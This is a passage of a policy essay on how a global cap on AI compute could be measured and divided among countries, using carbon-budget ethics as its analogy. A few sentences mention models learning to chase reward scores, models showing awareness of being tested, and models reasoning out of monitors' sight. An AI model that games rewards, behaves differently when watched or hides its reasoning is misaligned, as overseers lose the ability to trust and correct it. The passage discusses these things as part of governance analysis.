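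Climate negotiators already accept an exchange rate of this kind when they convert methane emissions into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, although methane breaks down much faster. A tonne of methane traps roughly 80 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and roughly 30 times as much over a century. The choice of period matters a lot to countries with many cattle, such as New Zealand. But scientists agree closely on how methane behaves, and the dispute is mostly about which period to use.

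Researchers disagree about the rate for algorithms, and there may be no single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique is worth 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵. If the index used the larger figure for everyone, a university in Nairobi doing small runs would have an efficiency gain counted against it that it had hardly received. An index that varied with the size of the run would be fairer, but negotiators would have to agree on many more numbers.

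A single worldwide index would also miss differences between developers. To measure them, auditors would have to read each company's training code, which contains some of its most valuable secrets. If the limit were adjusted for these differences and a French laboratory found a way to train the same model with half the compute, each of its FLOP would count double, so France's allowance would cover half as many of them.

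A limit on effective compute counts algorithmic improvements against a country's allowance. Under a carbon budget, a country that learns to make more steel per tonne of carbon dioxide keeps the extra steel, because the tonne still does the same harm. An algorithm that gets more capability from a FLOP also gets more danger from it, so there is a real safety case for counting the improvement. But if every discovery uses up some of the allowance, laboratories have a strong reason to hide their discoveries, and auditors would depend on those laboratories' cooperation.

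### Pretraining loss

A limit could instead apply to the model itself, regardless of how its developer made it. The most discussed measure is pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) proposed it in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Developers average this over *N* tokens of text that the model has not seen before:

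loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that training a good predictor creates most of a model's intelligence, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Pretraining loss, which measures a model's prediction error, also has practical advantages over ordinary tests. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't quickly reach a maximum score, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models and finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from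 2022 through 2025.

Comparing companies is harder because loss depends on the test data and on how each company splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own unpublished code, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but the gap doesn't show that Claude predicts better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily. Countries would disagree even about its language, though, because a model trained mainly on Chinese text would do worse on a test in English and so would look further below the limit than it was.

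Kaplan replied in December with three objections. He values loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the exchange, gives the comparisons. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index, and the losses are comparable only within each company.

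| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

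Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their product. They could change the final stage of pretraining, or train for something other than predicting the next token, and customers wouldn't mind because they don't pay for a low loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not agree on whether a subtler change was cheating.

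He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Stronger pretraining is also risky because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

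The two men disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki himself said that his measure neglects later training, among other weaknesses, and proposed using it alongside others. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit as one part of a wider system, but they warn that companies could build up unused algorithmic improvements while the limit is in force. Kaplan wants to add tests of finished models, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and evaluators inside the companies who can examine unreleased systems.

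However, these measures can't be divided among countries, because capability scores can't be added together. Two models that score 140 are not equivalent to one that scores 280. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score, and Anthropic has adapted it with hundreds of mostly internal tests. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute behind the index, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Governments could agree that no model may score above 180, but they couldn't give the United States 60 percent of 180. A capability limit is therefore a ceiling on each model, like the limit on training runs.

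### What 10²⁶ FLOP no longer limits

Kaplan's article also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

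California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers face their strictest rules. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. By the same reasoning, the current threshold favours developers with the best algorithms.

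Treaty drafts with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP leave a larger margin, but algorithmic progress would soon erode it unless the treaty also stopped that progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs in about four years. At sixfold progress a year, it would take about two and a half years, and at sixtyfold a little over one. Algorithmic progress also makes secret projects easier, since they can use a smaller cluster.

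The disclosure is a weaker objection to limits on total compute. At full speed, the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. An illustrative budget of half that would still cover about 2,700 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could never have worked by leaving too little compute for a single frontier run. But companies also use enormous amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A limit on total compute would slow that research even if every final training run were small.

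### Equal allowances that are worth different amounts

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China each received 10²⁶ FLOP and American algorithms were six months ahead. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the American allowance would provide about 2.4 times as much effective compute. A cap prevents a country with weaker algorithms from compensating by using more chips, so secret algorithms become more valuable and their owners have even less reason to share them.

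Publishing algorithms would make compute allowances fairer by equalising how much capability countries can get from each FLOP, but it would also help anyone with a hidden cluster. Plan A, a proposal described in the discussion started by backslashN, would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, such clusters are smaller and harder to find than the plan assumed.

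Counting chips leaves the algorithmic advantage in place and adds another for countries with better hardware. Epoch AI counts six of Nvidia's older A100s as 1.9 H100-equivalents, and a batch of 50,000 chips, mostly newer B200s, as 111,000. Under a limit on the number of chips, a country that could buy the newer ones would therefore get about seven times as much computing power as a country limited to A100s. The United States restricts who can buy the newer chips through export controls, so it would largely control how much computing power China got from its allowance.

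H100-equivalents remove most of that advantage, but they measure a chip's peak speed, which some users can't reach. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chips as closing the gap in specifications while their software remains unstable and poorly documented. Those chips would count against China's allowance at their rated speed, so China would get less useful work from the same allowance.

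H100-equivalents are still probably the best of these units for a budget that governments want to divide. Inspectors could count chips without reading anyone's code, and negotiators could lower the total as algorithms improved. The drawback is that an equal allowance on paper would be worth most to the United States, which has the best chips and software and, for now, probably the best algorithms.

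## Setting aside compute for basic needs

Negotiators who had agreed to count compute in H100-equivalents could still reserve part of the budget for basic needs before dividing the rest. The American philosopher Henry Shue made the case for doing this with carbon. He distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions, which would give the emissions from a poor family's stove priority over those from a weekend flight.

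### Subsistence and luxury emissions

Shue (1993), in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, argued against cutting emissions wherever it costs least. The argument has four steps:

1. The world must limit total emissions, so some people will have to give some up.
2. Some emissions are necessary for survival or a minimally decent life, as long as people have no other affordable way to cook, keep warm and grow food. Others are inessential or even frivolous.
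3. It is unfair to ask some people to "surrender necessities so that other people can retain luxuries".
4. Subsistence emissions therefore have priority, and the cuts should fall on luxury emissions even if cuts elsewhere would be cheaper.

A later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, explains that Shue's distinction dates from 1992 and was meant to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from being priced out of energy by cap-and-trade markets. Under cap-and-trade, governments limit total emissions and let people buy and sell allowances.

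Shue (1994), in *After You*, argues that the poor have to emit more to escape poverty. Even if the world only had to hold total emissions steady, the rich would have to cut theirs by at least as much. For example, if the poor needed to emit another 3 billion tonnes a year, the rich would have to cut 3 billion.

The second step is the hardest to apply. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in Indiana, points out that although everyone needs food, not all the emissions from a person's diet are subsistence emissions. The distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions also applies to uses of fuel rather than to countries, since a pensioner in Toronto needs some heating and some people in Lagos fly by private jet.

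### Caney's objection

Caney (2012) argues in *Just Emissions* that nobody needs to emit carbon dioxide for its own sake. He uses this point mainly against equal per-capita shares, but extends it to any principle that guarantees each person a minimum of emissions. Suppose one person may emit a tonne and another only three-quarters of a tonne, but the second has more efficient equipment and gets the same energy from the smaller allowance. Caney thinks it would be very odd to call this unfair, since both can do the same things.

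Caney would therefore start from what people are entitled to, such as enough food and basic health care. An allocator would work out how much energy that takes, and then how much of that energy has to come from fossil fuels, which changes as substitutes become available. Tim Hayward, another political philosopher, goes further and denies that there is any human right to pollute. Caney disagrees, because protecting someone's life or health can require a right to emit.

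Shue had already conceded much of this. *After You* grants that a switch to carbon-free energy would let economies grow without adding to global warming, and sets the possibility aside only because politicians were not pursuing it. The later article refers instead to subsistence energy and luxury energy. So the objection narrows Shue's claim but doesn't refute it, because a family that can afford only charcoal still has a claim to burn it until somebody offers them something better.

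Compute is even further removed from basic needs. A farmer in Malawi needs a harvest, and compute may help by running a language model that advises on when to plant. But an agronomist or a radio programme could also give that advice, and a farmer without electricity might get more from a power line than from any allowance of chips.

### Sorting the uses of compute

Some uses of compute still serve basic needs, at least where the alternatives are missing. The table sorts six examples.

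| Use | Does it meet a basic need? | Training or inference? | Would a limit on frontier training affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Yes, if it gives early warning of outbreaks | Small training runs, then inference | No |
| Crop advice | Yes, for farmers who live off their harvest | Mostly inference | No |
| Teaching | Yes, for basic schooling where teachers are scarce | Mostly inference | No |
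| Models for small languages | Indirectly, if people can't otherwise get health or legal information | Further training of an existing model, then inference | No |
| Image generation for entertainment | No | Mostly inference | No |
| A frontier training run | Not by itself | Training | Yes |

Under a run ceiling, no use that meets a basic need would require an exemption. Suppose a university in Peru adapted a free model with 8 billion parameters to Quechua, using 100 million tokens of text. This would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. One H100 running at full speed could do it in about 80 minutes. The run would be about 2,000 times smaller than the smallest run that developers would report under the 2025 draft treaty.

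A compute budget, by contrast, counts every chip, including those used by hospitals. If allowances became scarce and expensive, an animation studio could outbid a clinic for them, a danger that Shue worried about in carbon markets. A reserve for basic needs would prevent this.

The reserve could be small. Suppose a billion children each exchanged 10,000 tokens with an AI tutor on 200 days a year, and the tutor had 30 billion parameters. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the tutoring would take 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁵), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 0.02 percent of what the world's AI chips could perform in a year at full speed. Chips that serve users often run far below full speed, but even at a twentieth of full speed, the tutor would need less than half a unit in the 100-unit example. A much larger model would need more.

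Caney considers it quite possible that meeting everyone's basic needs would use up all the carbon emissions the world can still permit. Under a limit on compute, by contrast, governments could probably meet such needs many times over and still have nearly the whole budget left to divide.

### Needs that might require a frontier run

The strongest candidates for an exception are drug discovery and national cyber defence. Most specialised models for drug discovery are far below the frontier. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²² FLOP to train, according to a rough estimate from its chips and training time. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴. That is about a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but just over the ceiling in the draft treaties. An exemption for biology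 would also have to exclude dangerous specialised models.

A more capable general model might still speed up medical research, and people may die waiting for the drugs. At most, this is an argument for allowing a supervised training run somewhere and sharing the results. It doesn't show that Bangladesh needs an allowance large enough to train its own frontier model, because a drug discovered in Boston would also work for patients in Dhaka.

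The case for setting aside compute for cyber defence is harder to dismiss. An attack that shuts down hospitals or water pumps directly threatens basic needs, and a defender using an old model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds. Access to another country's finished model would help only if the defender could trust the supplier not to withdraw it in a crisis. Caney makes the same point about alternative energy, which may be an imperfect substitute if it comes from an unpredictable country.

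A model that can find flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in other countries' networks. If every government could exempt a frontier training run by calling it defence, the limit would have very little effect. Guaranteed access to a defensive model, perhaps through an international body, would meet the need for defence at much less risk.

### Running a reserve

Suppose governments set aside 2 of the 50 units and divided the other 48 in proportion to present use. The United States would get about 34.6 units, China 4.8 and the rest of the world 8.6. The American share would be only 1.4 units smaller than without a reserve, so this reduction is unlikely to be the main obstacle to setting one aside.

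Governments could distribute the reserve according to how many people in each country lack adequate schools and clinics, or fall below an income line like the development threshold in the Greenhouse Development Rights framework. A health ministry, for example, would apply for part of the reserve and register the chips, the service they provide and the company that runs them. Very small clusters could be exempt automatically, so that a village school would not have to do this paperwork.

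The ministry should not be able to sell its part. Caney describes how the economist James Tobin defended food rations that families could not trade, so that parents wouldn't bargain away their children's vitamins. Shue has argued that some emission rights should be impossible to sell, because governments don't always act in their people's interests. The same worry applies to a minister who could lease the country's tutoring chips to a foreign AI company.

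### What frontier companies use

Limiting only frontier developers wouldn't work under the illustrative cap, although it would be simpler, because the five largest consumers among them probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20 to 30 percent. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent.

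Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. They depend partly on how long buyers take to install new chips, because a longer delay means fewer chips in operation and a larger share for the frontier companies.

If the five frontier companies used 40 of the 100 units, everyone else would use 60. Exempting everyone else would therefore exceed the cap of 50 even if the frontier companies used nothing. Much of this other use is also far from a basic need. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Smaller language models, image generation, robotics and biology use some of the rest.

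The share of compute outside the frontier companies is likely to shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. By then, most clinics and schools that used AI might be customers of those two companies, and a limit on the companies' total compute would also affect those clinics and schools.

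### Dividing compute by purpose

Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by limiting what a company does with its compute. They want to shrink capabilities research, which includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers far more than the final training run, including models that companies train but never release, as Denain and Wu note.

The table gives the percentages in their example. They are illustrations, not measurements of any company.

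| Purpose | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second and third rows make up the 66 and 20 percent that count towards the limit. The compute for customers more than doubles, so a clinic could have more AI available under this plan than without it. IFP, a Washington think tank, also proposes moving compute towards inference and new applications, but only once automated AI research has crossed a risk threshold. Dean and Larsen give a rough estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

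The 51 percent that serves customers includes the cartoon studio, so not all of it meets basic needs. This matters if customers ever have to give something up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research. In its model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. The model limits customers' losses with one overall service budget. By Shue's reasoning, a regulator would also have to consider which customers lose, and protect the clinic before the studio.

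Each company's audited figures would appear perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects picked at random from those the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit wouldn't be robust enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then.

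An error of 6 percent is impressively small for an audit but large for a safety limit. If it means 6 percent of a company's compute, that is about 100,000 of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At full speed, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks. The error would also be larger than the illustrative reserve for basic needs, which is 4 percent of the cap.

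### Relabelled chips

India subsidised kerosene for decades so that poor households could cook and light their homes, but dealers diverted much of it to mix into diesel. Compute set aside for basic needs is even easier to divert, because a chip that answers farmers' questions during the day can train a model at night without being moved. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs verified reports because a company can otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored compute.

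Labelling the chips "inference only" would not be enough, because reinforcement learning uses inference to produce the many attempts at a task that a model then learns from. A company could also have an outside firm run its experiments, which would then not appear in the company's own accounts. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and misclassified research, and warn that both can happen without any intent to deceive.

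Even a small reserve would be worth stealing. Two units in the 100-unit example represent about 340,000 H100-equivalents, which could do a hundred training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at full speed, and perhaps forty in practice. Governments would therefore need to cap any single run on the reserve at about 10²² FLOP, whatever they decided about the rest of the budget. That would leave ample room for the Quechua model. Spreading the chips over many small sites would make a large training run harder still, though it would do little to stop a company from using the chips to generate training data.

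Inspectors could worry much less about frivolous use, because a school that used its tutoring chips to make cartoons would waste part of the reserve but create almost no danger. The more important rule would forbid training other models on what the reserved chips produce. A strict version would also stop a ministry from improving its own crop adviser with the answers that had helped farmers most, a real drawback but probably worth accepting.

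## Giving every country an equal share per person

Whether or not governments set up a reserve for basic needs, they would still have nearly the whole budget to divide. The simplest rule, equal per-capita shares, divides it by population:

allowance = cap × national population ÷ world population

Calculating each country's share requires only the cap and the UN's population figures. A country's wealth, past use and current stock of chips do not affect its share.

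### Equal shares in the 100-unit example

The United States would get 50 × 347 million ÷ 8,230 million, or about 2.1 units. The table compares equal shares with grandfathering, under which every country would cut its use by half. All the allowances are illustrative and leave out the small reserve.

| | Present use | Grandfathered share | Equal share per person | Change from present use to equal share |
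|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 36 | 2.1 | −97% |
| China | 10 | 5 | 8.6 | −14% |
| Rest of the world | 18 | 9 | 39.3 | +118% |
| World | 100 | 50 | 50 | −50% |

The United States would face nearly as large a cut if the total were not halved. If governments left the cap at 100 units, equal shares would give it only 4.2, which is 94 percent less than it uses now. The same rule has always implied a smaller American cut for carbon. Around the turn of the century, the United States had about 5 percent of the world's people and produced about a quarter of its carbon dioxide, so equal shares of an unchanged total would have required a cut of about 80 percent.

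The cap is equivalent to one H100 for about every 960 people. The United States would get about 360,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. India would get about 1.5 million, slightly more than China. Luxembourg would get about 700, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The 97 percent figure counts compute in the country where the chips are. Counting it where the users are would lower the American total, though nobody has good figures for how much. But even if half of the 72 units served people abroad, Americans would still have to cut their use by 94 percent, from 36 units to 2.1.

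### Who gets credit for the oceans and forests

The usual argument for equal shares per person comes from a dispute over how to count each country's greenhouse gas emissions. Agarwal and Narain wrote their 1991 pamphlet, *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, in reply to the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington. WRI had ranked countries by how much greenhouse gas each one added to the atmosphere, with India and China near the top. The ranking depended on which countries got credit for the gas that oceans and forests absorb.

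WRI in effect gave each country credit in proportion to its emissions:

net emissions = emissions × (1 − amount absorbed ÷ world emissions)

Agarwal and Narain gave credit in proportion to population:

net emissions = emissions − amount absorbed × share of world population

Suppose the world emits 100 tonnes and nature absorbs 50. A country with 5 percent of the world's people emits 25 tonnes, roughly the American position at the time. It adds 12.5 tonnes to the atmosphere by WRI's method and 22.5 by Agarwal and Narain's. Another country has 16 percent of the people and emits 6 tonnes, roughly India's position. It adds 3 tonnes by WRI's method. Agarwal and Narain's method gives it a credit of 8 tonnes, so it adds nothing and could emit 2 more.

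WRI's formula gave the largest emitters most of the credit, which is grandfathering, even though it looked neutral. The population formula also had critics. One, in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, accused Agarwal and Narain of "ingenious data manipulation" of their own and called population an unrelated basis for dividing natural sinks, but saw some justice in their political argument.

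In the same year, *Inter-generational and Spatial Equity Issues of Carbon Accounts* (Grübler and Fujii, 1991) used the same idea, calculating future emission allowances on the principle that every human being has an equal right to emit each year.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known defence of equal shares in "One Atmosphere", a chapter of his 2002 book *One World*. He asks readers to picture a village where everyone pours waste down a giant sink. While the sink can carry all the waste away, nobody's waste harms anyone else. Once it backs up, the villagers need a rule for how much each person may pour, and having always poured the most doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a larger share.

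Singer knew that a rule based on past emissions would be even harder on rich countries. He chose equal shares from the present onwards partly because they are simple, and he thought them generous to rich countries because they leave out past emissions. His later commentary, *Ethics and Climate Change* (2006), argued that industrialised countries should be doing much more on any plausible principle. Some others who wanted deeper cuts from rich countries rejected his rule. Greenhouse Development Rights' *GDRs in Climate Ethics* (2010) announces an anthology that contains both Singer's chapter and an essay presenting the GDRs scheme as "more fair" than equal shares.

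### Whether the argument works for chips

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a limited resource that everyone uses.
2. Nobody made it.
3. Nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else.
4. When nobody has a better claim to a limited resource, each person should get an equal share.

Even for carbon, these premises are open to dispute. *Common atmospheric ownership and equal emissions entitlements* (Moellendorf 2011) examines the idea that everyone shares a property right in the atmosphere, which some environmental groups treat as the foundation of equal entitlements. The fourth premise is also less obvious than it seems. Nobody made the high seas, but governments manage much of the activity there under common rules, and nobody has proposed giving each person an equal patch of ocean.

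The argument fails when applied directly to compute, because a data centre is not a resource that everyone uses. The owner of a data centre in Texas can keep other people out, and companies can build another if demand rises, whereas there is only one atmosphere.

The second premise is false for chips, because engineers at Nvidia design them, factories in Taiwan produce them, and technology companies pay for them. The third premise also fails, because someone who bought a chip has a better claim to it than a stranger does.

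AI companies also rely on things they didn't make or pay for. Their models learn from text that millions of people wrote, and much of the underlying science came from publicly funded universities. That may well give the public a claim to some of the profits, but it is a poor reason to give countries equal shares of hardware per person, because a person's contribution to the training data has little to do with how many chips their country should run. English speakers wrote a disproportionate amount of the text, so dividing chips by contribution would again favour the United States and Britain.

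### Sharing what the world can safely bear

People make power stations, just as they make chips, but owning a power station doesn't give a company ownership of the air above it. Chips correspond to the power stations in the carbon argument, and the limited amount of AI development that the world can safely bear corresponds to the atmosphere. Nobody made the atmosphere or that safe limit. Fisheries have the same structure. A trawler's owner owns the boat but not the fish in the sea, so a government can set a catch quota without confiscating boats.

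This version deals well with the objection about ownership. A company that has bought 100,000 chips may keep them, sell them or pass them on to its successors, but that doesn't entitle it to run them regardless of the danger to people elsewhere. A cap would create a limited number of permissions to run chips that nobody owned beforehand. Current users might deserve time to adjust, or compensation for investments made in good faith, but these are much weaker claims than a permanent right to 72 percent.

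One problem with equal shares per person is that people can increase the amount of AI development that is safe. If a laboratory in London found a reliable way to detect when a model was deceiving its users, governments could reasonably raise the cap, say from 50 units to 60. The researchers would seem to have a better claim to the extra 10 units than people who did nothing. The Kyoto Protocol similarly credited countries for planting forests, but forests change a carbon budget only modestly, while safety research could change an AI budget severalfold. Most of that research takes place in a few rich countries, so rewarding it with allowances would move each country's share back towards its present use.

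A defender of equal shares could answer that governments should pay for safety research with money and divide the extra units equally. Developers can also shrink the safe amount, for example by publishing a dangerous technique, and nobody suggests reducing their countries' allowances for that. I think this answer adequately defends the second premise.

A harder objection to answer is that the size of the total also depends on who uses it. A carbon budget stays the same however governments divide it, but a unit of compute is less dangerous with a careful developer under inspection than with a careless one. A total of fifty units might be tolerable if divided among ten countries but reckless if divided among 190, or the other way round if concentration turned out to be the greater danger. Governments therefore can't set the total first and then treat its division as purely a question of fairness.

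Any amount of compute that is called "safe" still carries some risk, which governments accept on everyone's behalf. Giving each person an equal share of compute is only one way to compensate people for that risk, and it is a bad way to compensate someone without electricity.

The replacement therefore removes the best argument for grandfathering and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants more than an equal share, but it does not show that every person is owed 1/960 of an H100.

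### Unequal needs

Caney's main objection to equal shares is that people need different amounts of a resource to live equally well. He also questions dividing emissions equally without considering what else people have. If one person has land, savings and a good hospital nearby, and another has none of these, giving both the same emissions allowance does not narrow the gap between them.

With compute, it isn't even clear which countries should get more. Niger has far fewer doctors per person than Norway, so an AI system that helps with diagnosis could do more good there, and an allocation based on need would favour Niger. But Norway has the power supply, technicians and digital records to use such a system at once, so an allocation based on readiness would favour Norway.

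Defenders of equal shares reply that a simple rule protects the allocation from special pleading. If shares depended on need, every government could argue that its case was exceptional, as Canada could by citing its cold winters to seek a larger carbon share. This reply is stronger for compute than for carbon, because a small reserve of compute could cover the most urgent needs.

### Population growth

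If allowances were adjusted each year to match population, a government could gain from population growth. The critic of Agarwal and Narain noticed this, since most of the world's population growth was in developing countries.

Dividing compute equally per person would give governments only a tiny incentive to raise the birth rate. One more person would bring a country about a thousandth of an H100, a chip that sold for around $30,000 when it was new. Even if scarcity made the allowance worth ten times as much as the hardware, an additional person's share would be worth roughly $300.

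Negotiators can remove the incentive by basing allowances on each country's population in a single year, though they would argue about which year. Singer suggested using a forecast for a future date, so that countries with many young people wouldn't lose out. The UN projects that China's share of the world's population will fall from 17.2 percent in 2025 to about 13 percent in 2050, while Nigeria's will rise from 2.9 to 3.7 percent. Moving the base year from 2025 to 2050 would reduce China's allowance under the illustrative cap from 8.6 units to 6.5 and raise Nigeria's from 1.4 to 1.9. For an AI treaty meant to last five or ten years, the latest census would probably be good enough.

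### Governments as the recipients

The law professors Posner and Sunstein (2009), in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, object that equal shares per person would go to governments rather than to individuals. *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation* (2013) describes the usual design, in which countries give or sell their permits to firms, and the firms use them or sell them on. This process does not ensure that poor families receive any of the money.

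The objection is more serious for compute than for carbon. A corrupt minister can steal from the public by selling carbon permits, but one who keeps a compute allowance can also use it to surveil the public. Equal shares per person would give the governments of populous authoritarian countries large allowances on behalf of citizens who have no say in how they are used.

In principle, a treaty could require countries to give each person a credit for AI services, much as Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. Even running at a twentieth of full speed, one person's share, 1/960 of an H100, could produce about 27 million tokens a year from the 30-billion-parameter tutor described earlier. That is more than ten times what each pupil in that example used. But governments that already ignore their citizens' interests would have to administer the credits.

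In *Justice and Climate Change*, Posner and Sunstein grant that equal shares per person would do much more for poor people than an allocation based on existing emissions. But they object that population is a crude proxy for poverty, since a person in Japan would get as much as a person in Chad. They would rather help poor countries directly, for instance by paying for adaptation to climate change.

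They also warn that insisting on equal shares might make a treaty impossible, which would be worst for the countries most exposed to climate change. The warning applies even more strongly to AI, because the United States would face a cut of 97 percent. A long transition from present use could soften the cut, but a country that expected to end up with 2.1 units would still have little reason to sign. This doesn't make equal shares unjust, but poor countries could lose by demanding them if the alternative to a treaty is an unrestricted race whose risks they share.

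### An actual quota that ignored population

A government that starts from security may divide compute very differently, as the Biden administration did in its export rule of January 2025. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, had no national quota. Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal. Every other country got the same quota of about 50,000 H100s.

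The quota covered the total number of chips installed from 2025 through 2027, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its quota doubled. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the doubled quota at about 100,000 high-end chips.

The table compares the basic quota with equal shares of the illustrative cap.

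| | Population (millions) | Basic quota (H100s) | Quota per million people | Illustrative equal share (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 50,000 | 34 | 1,520,000 |
| Nigeria | 238 | 50,000 | 210 | 247,000 |
| Algeria | 47 | 50,000 | 1,100 | 49,000 |
| Singapore | 5.9 | 50,000 | 8,500 | 6,100 |
| Luxembourg | 0.7 | 50,000 | 74,000 | 700 |

Luxembourg's quota per person was more than 2,000 times India's. Equal shares per person and a flat quota per country give nearly the same result for a country with Algeria's population. Countries with more people would do better with equal shares, and those with fewer would do better with the flat quota.

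The Bureau intended the quota to let these countries develop any model short of the frontier, and its rationale had nothing to do with fairness between people. A cluster large enough to train a dangerous model is equally dangerous in a country of one million people or one billion. On this reasoning a uniform limit makes sense, but it resembles a ceiling on training runs more than a division of a common resource.

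National quotas were also only part of the system. An approved company could build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a single country by 2027, more than six times the basic quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips would not have counted against the host country's quota. Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a broader authorisation, but could place no more than 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside those 19. American companies with this authorisation also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, which came close to making the existing American lead a legal requirement.

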